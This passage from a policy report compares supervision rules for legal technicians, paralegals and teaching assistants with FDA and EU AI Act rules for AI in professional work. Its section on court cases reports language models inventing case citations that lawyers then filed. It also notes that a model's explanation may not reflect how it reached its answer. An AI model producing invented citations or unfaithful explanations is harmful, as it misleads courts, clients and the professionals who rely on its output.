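|---|---|---|---|---|
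| Washington | Approved 2012, since closed to new entrants | Family law | 3,000 | 38 active at closure |
| Utah | 2018 | Family law, debt collection, eviction | 1,500 | 32 by 2024 |
| Arizona | 2021 | Family law, smaller civil cases, minor crimes with no risk of jail, administrative law | Depends on the route | 22 by 2022 |
| Oregon | 2024 | Family law, landlord and tenant | 1,500, or 750 for law graduates | First 10 in March 2024 |
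| Colorado | 2024 | Family law | 1,500, including 500 in family law | First group in June 2024 |

Washington's Supreme Court voted in 2020 to end new admissions but let existing technicians continue practising. Money was a large part of the reason. The state bar had subsidised the programme out of lawyers' dues, at a cost of more than a million dollars, or over $26,000 for each of the 38 technicians. When the technicians' board asked for more money to expand into other fields, the bar objected and the court sided with the bar. The technicians were meant to compete with the lawyers who were paying for the programme, so it is hard to tell how much of the lawyers' objection was about cost.

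The later states loosened the rules. Utah halved the required supervised hours. Arizona accepts long experience as a paralegal in place of some of the education and lets its licensees speak in court. Colorado's licensees may make opening and closing statements but may not question witnesses. Minnesota, which made its pilot permanent in 2025, allows court appearances but keeps a lawyer in charge.

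People who have studied these schemes report few if any complaints about the quality of the work. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the schemes are tiny and many licensees work inside law firms, where a lawyer may still check their work. Nine of Oregon's first ten licensees came from a single firm. Prices have fallen less than reformers hoped. Washington's technicians could charge over $100 an hour, less than most lawyers charge but far too much for a poor tenant.

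The licences were expensive because every entrant had to pay for her own training and then live on the fees. The costs would be different for software, since a state could test a system once and thousands of people could use it. California has no limited licence, and its legislature told the state bar to stop work on one.

### How the supervision rule reached software

In 2012 the ABA changed one word in the title of Rule 5.3, from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance". Although people now often cite the change as proof that the rule covers AI, according to Fucile the ABA wanted to make clear that the rule applies to outside contractors as well as employees, and he thinks both versions are plainly about humans. ABA Journal's *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing*, which reported the vote, also treats the amendments as a response to outsourcing.

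The rules came to cover some software through a comment on outside services, which Massachusetts also adopted. The comment's examples of nonlawyer help include an internet service that stores client information. The lawyer must make reasonable efforts to see that such a company works in a way that fits her duties. MyShingle (2011), a blog for lawyers in small practices, had objected to supervising cloud storage as if it were a person, because lawyers had always relied on banks and telephones without supervising them.

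A guest on the podcast Technically Legal (2021) argued from the new title that AI is a form of "assistance", so lawyers must supervise the training of its algorithms. A firm that builds its own tool might be able to do that, but a lawyer with a ChatGPT subscription has no say in how OpenAI trains the model.

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, though they need not become experts. They may not rely on the tool alone for work that calls for professional judgement, such as advising a client or negotiating a claim. Managers must set clear policies on its use, and supervisors must ensure that lawyers and nonlawyers are trained to follow them. Lawyers must also get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information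 into a tool that learns from users' input, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.

How much checking the committee expects depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who wants summaries of a large set of contracts may not have to read them all. She can give the tool a kind of competency test by reading a smaller set herself and comparing them with its summaries, then rely on it for the rest if the summaries prove accurate. The opinion also covers billing for work done with these tools. If a lawyer spends 15 minutes entering information and the tool writes a pleading, she may bill by the hour for those 15 minutes and for the time she spends reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved her.

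ABA opinions are not directly binding, and states have since taken different approaches. The Supreme Court of Arkansas (2025), in *In Re Amendments to the Arkansas Rules of Professional Conduct*, extended the rule for paralegals to AI. Since 11 December 2025, "nonlawyer assistance" in Arkansas has covered services by human staff and by tools such as generative AI. The court replaced "person" with "nonlawyer assistance" throughout the rule, so a lawyer must now make reasonable efforts to ensure that software's conduct is compatible with her obligations. Paragraph (c) suits AI poorly because it still depends on whether the lawyer ordered the conduct or knew about it in time, and the usual problem with AI is that nobody checked its output.

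California's version of Rule 5.3 still applies to people rather than AI systems. Under the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lawyers would have to instruct and supervise their assistants in the use of AI, while checking an AI system's output would fall under the lawyer's own duties of competence and candour to the court. The state's Supreme Court had asked the bar in August 2025 to consider AI agents too, but the draft never used the term "agentic AI", according to Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*. The bar instead covered agents in its non-binding guidance. The draft rules are open for comment again until 12 January 2027, according to the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page.

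The California legislature moved faster, passing Senate Bill 574, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the bill, a lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law" to generative AI (California Courts Newsroom, *California lawmakers pass bill governing lawyers' use of AI*, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight reads this to mean that AI may help with research, drafting and document review, while the lawyer stays responsible for the underlying judgement and analysis (Carolino, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*, 2026). On this reading, the bill treats legal judgement as the nursing rule treats nursing judgement.

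The bill also bars court papers containing any citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified. Holland & Knight points out that this covers every citation, including those from a paralegal or a junior lawyer. The bill therefore tightens the supervision of people as well as AI. From January, Ms Ortiz's counterpart in California cannot rely on a trusted paralegal's check of the citations, or let an AI agent research, draft and file a motion on one instruction.

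### Invented citations as a test of the design

In law, the supervising professional is already responsible for AI errors, and more than three years of court cases show how well that works. In the first, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers said in his defence that he had not understood how the chatbot worked. As Fucile summarises the judge's response, lawyers must understand the technology they use and remain responsible for the work they produce with it.

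Researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-invented material listed more than 500 worldwide by late 2025 and more than 1,000 by the spring of 2026. Many involve people representing themselves, who have no supervisor to sanction. In July 2026, California lawmakers considering SB 574 read in an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*SB 574*, 2026) that both lawyers and judges had been relying carelessly on AI output.

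In *Garner v. Kadince*, a 2025 case, an unlicensed law clerk used ChatGPT to draft a petition, and the lawyer who signed it did not check the citations, at least one of which was to a case that did not exist. The Utah Court of Appeals ordered the lawyer to pay the other side's costs, refund his client and give $1,000 to a legal charity. The firm, which had no AI policy at the time, dismissed the clerk. The court held the lawyer responsible, as Rule 5.3 would, and did not have to decide how to classify ChatGPT.

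Responsibility is harder to assign when several lawyers share the work. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, also in 2025, a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to produce an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who built it into a brief without knowing that AI had been used. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. A court-appointed special master admitted that they had nearly persuaded him. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 and chose not to penalise any individual lawyer.

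Even if a firm does what paragraph (a) asks, its lawyers can still be sanctioned. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 case in Alabama, a senior lawyer ignored the firm's AI policy and added citations from ChatGPT to two motions. Judge Anna Manasco did not sanction the firm, but she publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case, referred them to the state bar and made them show her order to their other clients. She had concluded from the number of earlier cases that fines and embarrassment were not working.

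Penalties vary widely. A California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 in 2025 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were invented. It declined to award costs to the opposing lawyers, who had not noticed the fakes either. In a federal case in Oregon, fines and the other side's costs came to about $110,000. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* reports a Los Angeles judge's penalty for several motions with invented cases and quotations. The penalty was one cent below the amount that would have required the court to notify the state bar.

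Discipline through the licence, the strongest tool in this design, has been slower to take effect but is starting to. In July 2026 a State Bar judge in California said she would not send a lawyer accused of filing invented citations to the bar's alternative discipline programme, which is for lawyers with addiction or mental health problems. According to Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*, she was not sure there could be any grounds for doing so.

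The record doesn't give an error rate. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, and the database includes only the fakes that somebody caught, so its growth may partly reflect heavier use of AI and more suspicious judges. An invented case is about the easiest AI error to find. A lawyer with a legal database can look up a citation in a minute or two, and she could lose her licence if she doesn't. Some lawyers still skipped the check, presumably because they were using AI to save time. It takes far longer to notice that an AI system has subtly misread a real case, and nobody can count how many of those errors have got through.

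## How the rules for teaching assistants work

Teaching assistants listen to children read, help pupils who get stuck, translate for parents and support children with disabilities. American schools usually call them aides or paraprofessionals. As with nursing aides, the federal government attaches requirements to its funding. As with paralegals, there is no national registry, and the professional in charge has most of the control. Teaching differs from both fields in that researchers have run randomised experiments on assistants.

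### Qualifications and permitted duties

Title I is the main federal programme for schools with many poor children. The No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect on 8 January 2002, set conditions for assistants who help with teaching in schools that take Title I money. According to *Title I Paraprofessionals* (2004), the federal guidance to schools on the law, studies had found that many of these schools had assistants teaching without the education to do so.

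In 2004, an applicant for a teaching assistant's job at a Title I school needed a high school diploma and one of three qualifications listed in the U.S. Code's *Qualifications for teachers and paraprofessionals*: two years of college, an associate degree, or a pass in a state or local test of whether they knew reading, writing and maths well enough to help teach them. The college courses could be in any subject. Applicants who took the test had to pass before the school hired them, whereas new nursing aides can qualify on the job. If an assistant moved to another school district, the new district could accept the earlier test result but did not have to.

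Assistants already employed had until January 2006 to meet the requirements. Those who only translated or worked with parents needed just the diploma. The rules did not cover volunteers.

The law also listed what Lena could do. She could help manage the classroom, assist in a computer room or library, translate, and run activities for parents. She could tutor a child one to one, but only when the child would not otherwise be learning from a teacher. A school therefore could not take a struggling reader out of the teacher's lesson and give him Lena instead. Any other teaching had to be under the "direct supervision of a teacher". Each year the principal had to attest in writing that the school complied, and anyone could ask to see the statement.

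### What direct supervision meant

A regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) turned the phrase into a three-part test. The teacher must plan the activities that the assistant carries out, the teacher must evaluate the achievement of the pupils the assistant works with, and the assistant must work in "close and frequent physical proximity" to the teacher.

Suppose Mr Reyes, the teacher Lena assists, is teaching fractions to 24 nine-year-olds. He explains the idea and writes a practice sheet, and Lena goes through it with five children at a table in the same room. He marks the sheets that evening. This arrangement passes all three parts of the rule. It would fail if Lena took the five children to the library while he carried on with the rest of the class, even if she used the same sheet. The guidance gave almost exactly this case as an example of breaking the rule, along with a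 programme in which a teacher dropped in once or twice a week.

Under the guidance, assistants also should not introduce new skills, concepts or content, so Lena should not be the first to explain what a fraction is. This rule is the teaching counterpart of the ban on delegating nursing judgement, but it is narrower, because Lena still has to judge minute by minute why a child keeps getting the answer wrong.

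The proximity rule was much stricter than the periodic checks on home health aides.

### What is left of the federal rules in 2026

In 2015, Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which left much of the regulation of assistants to the states. The Texas Education Agency reproduces the new law's two clauses on assistants. The first requires states to ensure that assistants in Title I programmes meet the state's own certification requirements. The second requires states to have professional standards for assistants, including the qualifications in force the day before the new law was enacted.

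In August 2026, federal regulations still required teaching assistants to have a diploma and to have studied at college, earned a degree or passed a test, according to eCFR's *Qualifications of paraprofessionals*. The U.S. Department of Education's *Outdated or Superseded Regulations* (2018) deleted the rules on duties and direct supervision without inviting public comment, on the ground that the 2015 law had superseded them. The hiring rule still defines an assistant as someone who provides support "consistent with" the deleted section.

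Federal law still mentions supervision, but in weaker terms. State of North Dakota's *Title I Requirements* gives the current definition of a paraprofessional as someone employed in a school "under the supervision of a certified or licensed teacher". The word "direct" is gone, and federal law no longer specifies what supervision involves. Lena still needs her two years of college or her test result, but no federal rule now stops her from taking the five children to the library.

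States may set their own rules. Texas requires certified teachers to directly supervise assistants, and assistants must get a state certificate within a year of being hired, though charter schools are generally exempt. The Texas Education Agency's *Working with Paraprofessionals Field User Guide* (2021) still cited the federal rule three years after it was deleted, which suggests that many schools may not have noticed the change. Massachusetts kept its hiring requirements as they were, according to its Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA) Title I Paraprofessionals Hiring Requirements*.

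Special education has a separate federal rule, 34 CFR 300.156, which applies whether or not a school takes Title I money. States may let assistants help with special education if they are "appropriately trained and supervised" under state law, regulation or written policy (eCFR, *Personnel qualifications*, as in force in June 2026). The rule doesn't specify how many hours of training assistants need or how often they must be supervised. According to the *IDEA Part B Issue Brief* from ASHA, the professional association for speech and hearing specialists, the federal Education Department has explained that the underlying law does not let schools replace teachers with assistants.

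Each state therefore decides what "appropriately" means. New Hampshire Administrative Code's *Personnel Standards* require a certified special education teacher to design the plan that the assistant follows, and to supervise and observe the assistant at least once a week. Colorado changed its qualification rules for these assistants in March 2025, according to the Colorado Department of Education's *CDE Guidance on Paraprofessionals Serving IDEA-Eligible Students* (2025). Parents who doubt that a school's staff are qualified can complain to the state.

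### England's approach

English law starts from the work. *The Education (Specified Work) (England) Regulations 2012* (2012) reserve four activities for qualified teachers: planning and preparing lessons, delivering them, assessing pupils, and reporting on their progress. The regulations then list exceptions, such as trainee teachers and instructors with special skills. Under the exception that covers teaching assistants, someone without a teaching qualification may do any of the four if three conditions hold:

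- The work assists or supports a qualified teacher, or another teacher whom the head has nominated.
- That teacher directs and supervises the person, under arrangements that the head makes.
- The head is satisfied that the person has the skills, expertise and experience for it.

The English regulations set no minimum schooling for assistants and do not require the teacher to be nearby. They leave these matters to the head teacher, whereas American regulations used to specify them. An assistant whom the head trusts can teach a whole class new material, which the American guidance ruled out.

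Schools usually give that work to *higher level teaching assistants*. The role came out of a 2003 national agreement meant to raise standards and cut teachers' workload, according to NFER, an English education research organisation. Ministers approved standards for the role, and heads may consult them when deciding whether someone is ready. But the law contains no criteria for the title, and employers set their own, as The Key's *Higher level teaching assistant (HLTA)* explains to school leaders. The title is a voluntary certification, so a head can let an assistant without it teach.

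The regulations also have a large gap, because academies can decide for themselves how to use higher level assistants, according to The Key's *Higher level teaching assistants whole class responsibilities*. Academies are state-funded schools that run independently of local councils, and they include most English secondary schools.

Under the regulations, "delivering" a lesson includes delivery by distance learning or "computer aided techniques", so the rules still apply when a teacher puts a lesson on a screen. But they forbid only "a person" from doing the reserved work. They were written in 2012 for cases where a human chooses the program, and they don't make clear who is delivering the lesson if an AI agent plans it, teaches it and marks the answers. The American rules have the same gap because they cover employees. Some school districts have dealt with this by banning pupils from using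 generative AI.

### Adding an assistant to a class

All these rules are based on the assumption that an assistant helps pupils if she has some education and a teacher directs her. From 1985 to 1989, Tennessee's Project STAR (Student/Teacher Achievement Ratio) experiment tested the simpler question of whether a class learns more with an assistant than without one.

More than 11,000 children in 79 schools took part, from kindergarten to third grade. Each school randomly assigned children and teachers to one of three kinds of class: a small one with 13 to 17 pupils, a regular one with 22 to 25, or a regular one with a full-time assistant. Random assignment should have made the three groups alike at the start.

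The economist Alan Krueger reanalysed the data in 1999 and found that kindergarten children in small classes scored about five percentile points higher than those in regular classes, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are, and a gain of 0.2 would move a pupil from the middle of the range to about the 58th percentile.) A full-time assistant raised kindergarten scores by less than one percentile point, which Krueger could not distinguish from no effect.

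This doesn't prove that assistants are useless, for two reasons. From first grade on, the regular classes had an assistant for perhaps a quarter to a third of the time, so the experiment compared more help with less. Also, nobody prescribed what the assistants should do. Susan Gerber, Jeremy Finn and colleagues examined the second point in 2001, using surveys of how the STAR assistants spent their time. They found no clear sign that the mix of clerical and teaching duties made a difference, which weakens the case that the choice of tasks is what matters.

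### Pupils who got the most help

England had many more teaching assistants by the 2000s, and the government paid for a large study of them. Peter Blatchford, Rob Webster and colleagues in London ran the Deployment and Impact of Support Staff (DISS) project and published the main results in 2009. They followed about 8,200 pupils in seven year groups and measured their progress in English, maths and science over a school year. Teachers estimated how much of the time an assistant supported each pupil.

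There were 21 comparisons, one for each subject in each year group. In 16 of them, pupils with more support made less progress, and support did not have a positive effect in any.

Schools give assistants to struggling pupils, who may well learn more slowly whatever the school does. The researchers therefore controlled for pupils' earlier results, special educational needs, and background factors such as sex, ethnicity, first language and family income. In effect, they compared two children who began the year at the same level with the same recorded needs, one of whom had an assistant beside him for half of his lessons and the other for none. The child with the assistant still tended to make less progress.

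Those controls only partly answer the obvious objection. A teacher may send the assistant to a boy because his parents are separating or because he stopped paying attention in October, and neither reason is in his file. The researchers replied that schools allocate support mainly on the basis of earlier results and special needs. That is plausible, but things only the teacher knew could still explain part of the gap. DISS is good evidence that the usual arrangements were not closing the gap, and weaker evidence that assistants were widening it.

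The researchers also watched lessons and recorded what assistants and teachers said. This part of the project is more persuasive because its explanations come from direct observation. Three-quarters of teachers had never been trained to work with an assistant. About the same share had no set time to plan with one or hear back afterwards, so assistants often learned what a lesson was about by listening to it along with the pupils. Assistants spent most of their time with the lowest-attaining children, who in turn had less contact with the teacher. In the recordings, assistants tended to focus on getting the work finished, gave answers more readily than teachers did, and sometimes gave wrong explanations.

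The schools were failing on several of nursing's five rights of delegation. They assigned the children whose mistakes were hardest to interpret to the person with the least training.

American writing on special education contains similar complaints. Dagna's *Utilization of Paraprofessionals in Special Education* cites a 2005 paper by Etscheidt that found assistants badly undertrained for their roles, and a 2010 review by Giangreco, Suter and Doyle that argued the unintended harms often outweigh the benefits. These reviews of practice do not measure how much pupils lost.

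### Trials in Denmark and England

Simon Calmar Andersen and colleagues ran a randomised trial of teaching assistants in the sixth grade of about a hundred Danish schools. Some classes got an assistant with a teaching degree for 10.5 lessons a week. Others got one without a degree for 14.5 lessons a week, which cost about the same, and a third group got no assistant. Both kinds of assistant raised reading scores by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The gains lasted after the trial ended and were larger for children whose parents had less education. Effects on maths were smaller and less certain.

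The two Danish groups got similar results for similar money, but a degree may still make a difference. The assistants without one were in the room for 38% more lessons, so if the benefit is proportional to the time, each hour with the better-qualified adult helped more. A head with a fixed budget could reasonably choose either.

In England the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that the government set up to test teaching methods, has paid for trials in which assistants take a few children out of class for short, regular sessions. The assistants follow a programme that somebody else has designed, and they get training in it first.

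| Programme | What the assistant did | Who took part | Gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuffield Early Language Intervention | Small-group and individual sessions on spoken language for 20 weeks | 1,156 children aged 4 and 5 in 193 schools | 0.26 |
| 1stClass@Number | 30 half-hour maths lessons with groups of up to four | 532 children aged 6 and 7 in 133 schools | 0.18 |
| Catch Up Numeracy | Two 15-minute one-to-one sessions a week for 30 weeks | 324 primary pupils in 54 schools | 0.21 |

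Each of these gains is at least close to what STAR found for cutting class size by a third, and the programmes are much cheaper. They took place largely in corridors, libraries and spare rooms, away from the teacher, so several would have counted as inadequately supervised under the old American rule. The assistants had a plan, training that matched it and a small number of children whose needs somebody had already assessed. This met the first part of the direct supervision test and, to some extent, the second, but not the third.

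The Catch Up Numeracy trial included a second group of pupils who got the same amount of one-to-one time with an assistant, but without the programme, and they gained 0.27. Their gain seems to have come from regular time on a known weakness, and the trial detected no added benefit from the programme's materials. When the foundation later tested the programme in more schools, it found no gain, which often happens when people other than a method's developers run it.

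### How far the evidence goes

Together, the studies suggest that an assistant's effect depends more on her tasks, how well she prepares for them and how much contact she has with the teacher than on her formal qualifications. Webster, Blatchford and others have since advised English schools to focus on these factors, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The evidence on tasks is the strongest. Several randomised trials found gains of around 0.2 when assistants taught defined material to one child or a few, while STAR found almost no gain when they were simply in the classroom. But these trials took place in different decades and countries and used different tests, and a test that closely matches what a programme teaches will overstate its effect. The Danish assistants shared the teacher's ordinary lessons, without a scripted programme, and still did some good. Steven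 Hemelt, Helen Ladd and Calen Clifton used changes in state funding to estimate assistants' effect on test scores in North Carolina, and also found some benefit.

The evidence that preparation and contact with the teacher matter comes mostly from DISS, which offered them as an explanation for a pattern but did not vary them. The nearest thing to a direct test was the foundation's randomised trial of a programme, developed by the DISS researchers, that trained heads and teachers to use assistants better across the whole school. Pupils' English and maths results did not improve. Changing how a school uses its assistants may be harder than adding a half-hour session, or the trial may have been too short for the effects to appear.

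Few studies have tested whether formal qualifications matter. The best evidence is the Danish trial, which compared assistants who had a teaching degree with assistants who did not. The American rule instead requires two years of college in any subject, and no experiment supports that threshold. It probably survived in 2018, while the supervision rule did not, because it is easier to enforce. An official can check a college transcript in a minute, but she would have to visit the school to find out whether Mr Reyes planned Lena's session.

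Anyone adapting these rules for a tutoring agent would also be tempted to rely on a benchmark score, which is about as easy to file as a transcript. The DISS observations point to criteria that are harder to check, such as whether the agent gives away answers and whether the child who uses it most still gets time with the teacher. Trials of AI tutors supervised by humans have begun to measure some of these.

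## What product law already does about AI in professional work

A school can hire a teaching assistant on the strength of a college transcript, but a company that wants to sell software telling people with diabetes how much insulin to inject must first satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States. The product approach to AI has gone furthest in medicine. The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had passed 1,300 by December 2025, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026), and nearly 80% are for medical imaging.

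At its best, device law requires far more evidence than the rules for aides or paralegals. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system now called LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor reading the images. Its maker first ran a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care clinics, where it had to beat accuracy targets the researchers set in advance. The system found about 87% of the patients who had the disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those who did not.

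### How a device reaches the market

Most devices have to pass an easier test. The public file on UpDoc, an insulin app the FDA cleared in December 2025, shows how the process usually works.

Product law starts with intended use. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the FDA infers this mainly from labels, advertising and instructions. The maker of UpDoc claimed a narrow use for it. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the app gives adults with type 2 diabetes insulin instructions based on a clinician's treatment plan. It is available only on prescription, and people with type 1 diabetes should not use it.

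Suppose Dr Shah prescribes the app for Mr Lane. She enters his type of insulin, his starting and maximum doses, his target blood sugar and the rule for adjusting the dose. He tells the app his readings by voice or chat, and it works out his next dose from her rule. If he reports a symptom that her plan covers, the app may change the dose. For any other symptom, it locks and tells him to seek medical attention, according to the company's application summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter. Dr Shah keeps the clinical judgement, much as a nurse does when she delegates a task to an aide.

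The next step is to determine the device's risk class. Class I covers low-risk items such as bandages, class II covers moderate risks, and class III covers devices such as pacemakers. A class III device usually needs premarket approval, which means clinical trials. For most class II devices, the maker files a "510(k)" notification showing that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A moderate-risk device with no such predecessor can take the De Novo route, as LumineticsCore did. More than 96% of AI devices go through the 510(k) process, according to American Hospital Association figures in 24x7, a trade magazine for medical equipment managers.

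UpDoc's maker chose the 510(k) route and compared its app with d-Nav, an older insulin dose calculator. The FDA put UpDoc in class II, under a regulation for lung-function calculators that also covers drug-dose calculators. The company submitted software tests, a risk analysis, security documents and studies showing that patients and clinicians could use the app safely. The "Clinical Studies" section of the FDA's summary reads only "Not applicable". After an 85-day review, the FDA found UpDoc similar enough to the older calculator. The company did not have to show what happened to patients' blood sugar when they used the app.

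Makers also change software after they sell it. A change that could significantly affect safety normally needs a new filing, but since 2022 American law has let a maker agree on a *predetermined change control plan* with the FDA in advance. UpDoc's plan allows it to add languages and new insulin products, change the maximum dose a clinician can set, and support sliding scales, which tie a dose to the latest reading. Each update must pass every automated test, and none may alter the fixed logic that calculates doses. If the company departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety, it must file again. This does much to solve the problem of a system that changes between a hospital's tests in March and its use in April.

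### Reports and recalls

After a device is sold, its maker must report deaths and serious injuries it may have caused, and must fix or withdraw it if it is dangerous. Companies start most recalls themselves, though the FDA can order one.

In 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled version 2.7 of an iPhone app that works with its insulin pumps. A bug made the app crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery, and the FDA knew of 224 injuries. Tandem could send the same correction, version 2.7.1, to all users, though they had to install it.

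Reporting works well for a crash, because somebody notices it, but less well for a system that slowly gets worse at recognising sepsis in one group of patients, since no single case looks like a malfunction. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) raised this gap and asked the FDA to update its reporting system to deal with bias, invented output and "model drift", meaning a loss of accuracy as patients or data change.

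### Software outside device law

A good deal of clinical software never reaches the FDA. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support out of the definition of a device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as guidelines.
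- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation herself, so she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that suggests three antibiotics to a doctor and shows her the guideline behind each can meet all four conditions. The same program would be a device if it made those suggestions to a patient.

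In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exclusion. The 2022 version treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. The agency now does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* gives the example of a tool that uses a radiologist's findings to draft a summary with a diagnosis for her to revise and finalise. Software that analyses the images directly remains a device.

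The fourth condition depends on whether a doctor *can* check the software's reasoning, whether or not she does. Language models make the condition harder to apply, because a model's explanation of an answer may not match how the model arrived at it.

### Whether the FDA has authorised generative AI

*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI model. Bressman, a fellow at Penn LDI, attributed this to the exclusion and to companies working hard to keep their products out of the device category.

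In June 2026 UpDoc announced that its product was the first cleared medical software to use large language models that talk to patients, according to the law firm McGuireWoods in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. If the announcement concerns the app cleared in December, Bressman's count was already out of date. The FDA's public documents on that app describe a "Conversation Service" and never mention a language model.

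Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a device consultancy, infers from the patents and the FDA file that a language model probably collects facts from the patient and conventional software then calculates the dose. The analysis could not rule out that the company meant a later clearance. If the inference is correct, the main danger would be a wrong fact. If Mr Lane says "one eighteen, no, one eighty" and the model records 118, the software will calculate correctly from the wrong number.

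The FDA appears to have cleared a device with a generative model inside it, but it has not cleared a model to decide on treatment. Other products are at earlier stages. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports that a generative system that drafts chest X-ray reports received a "breakthrough" designation in March 2026. That status gets a company faster attention from the FDA but does not permit it to sell the device. Unpacked, from the mental health company Limbic, is on the market without authorisation, under an FDA pilot that lets makers gather much of their evidence after launch. Innolitics considers it the first generative device doing substantial clinical work in the United States with the FDA's explicit knowledge.

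### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The agency finds these devices hard to evaluate because they accept almost any input and can answer the same question differently each time. It writes that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" (quoted in DHInsights, *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026).

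The paper proposes an approach modelled on the professions. A system might first take the equivalent of a board exam, covering clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and how well its performance carries over to different patients. It would then undergo some real-world testing, such as running silently alongside clinicians. Examiners might compare it with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician.

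The amount of evidence the FDA wanted would depend on how directly the software drives a decision and how much harm a wrong output could do. Software that explains a cholesterol result would rank low on both, while an agent that changes heart medication by itself would rank high. The FDA's discussion paper treats agents as a special concern but suggests no separate framework for them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

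Many of these systems rely on a *foundation model*, a general model that another company built. The FDA would still expect the device maker to evaluate the finished device. The model's developer could voluntarily file technical information with the agency, and device makers could cite it with the developer's permission.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not policy, and formal guidance could take years. The agency says on its website that the paper is not even draft guidance and does not address whether new legal powers would be necessary. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA did not say which generative functions count as devices or how its risk grid fits the existing device classes.

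The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would be risky, because testing before sale is the product approach's clearest advantage and hospitals have already told the agency that monitoring after sale has gaps.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the proposal drew hundreds of comments. According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. Businesses supported the two-part risk test but wanted refinements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), also asked the agency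 not to apply the word "device" to software outside the legal definition.

In October the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organisation, sent the FDA its own proposals for oversight that matches the risk and leaves room for responsible innovation. Its requests to Congress in April were more specific. According to Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026), it asked for a ban on presenting chatbots as licensed clinicians, and for FDA review whenever a chatbot's output amounts to clinical care. The second request would base the test on what the chatbot does instead of what its maker intends, so a company would find it harder to avoid review by rewording its terms.

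### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act applies the product approach across the economy. Most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas. The listed areas have an exception for narrow or preparatory tasks. As a result, the Act covers professional work unevenly.

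| What the AI system does | High-risk? | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Marks exams or decides which pupils a school admits | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Sorts emergency patients by urgency | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Researches facts and law for a judge | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnoses disease as a medical device that needs outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Researches law or drafts motions for a lawyer | Usually not | |
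| Answers a pupil's questions without assessing her | Usually not | |

The strictest rules would therefore not apply to an agent that did Ben's paralegal work for Ms Ortiz, but they would apply to one that did the same research for the judge in her case.

The Act calls the company that develops a system and puts it on the market the *provider*. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, keep technical records, state its accuracy in the instructions and assess whether it complies with the Act before sale. For most of the listed uses, the provider does that assessment itself, without an outside review like the FDA's. The provider must then monitor the system and correct, withdraw or recall it if it breaks the rules. Because these duties fall on the provider, the regulator can pursue one company, however many hospitals or schools use the product.

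Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The provider must make it possible for those people to understand the system's limits, override it, stop it and stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Act sets no rule on how often they must check the system or how many agents one person may oversee at once.

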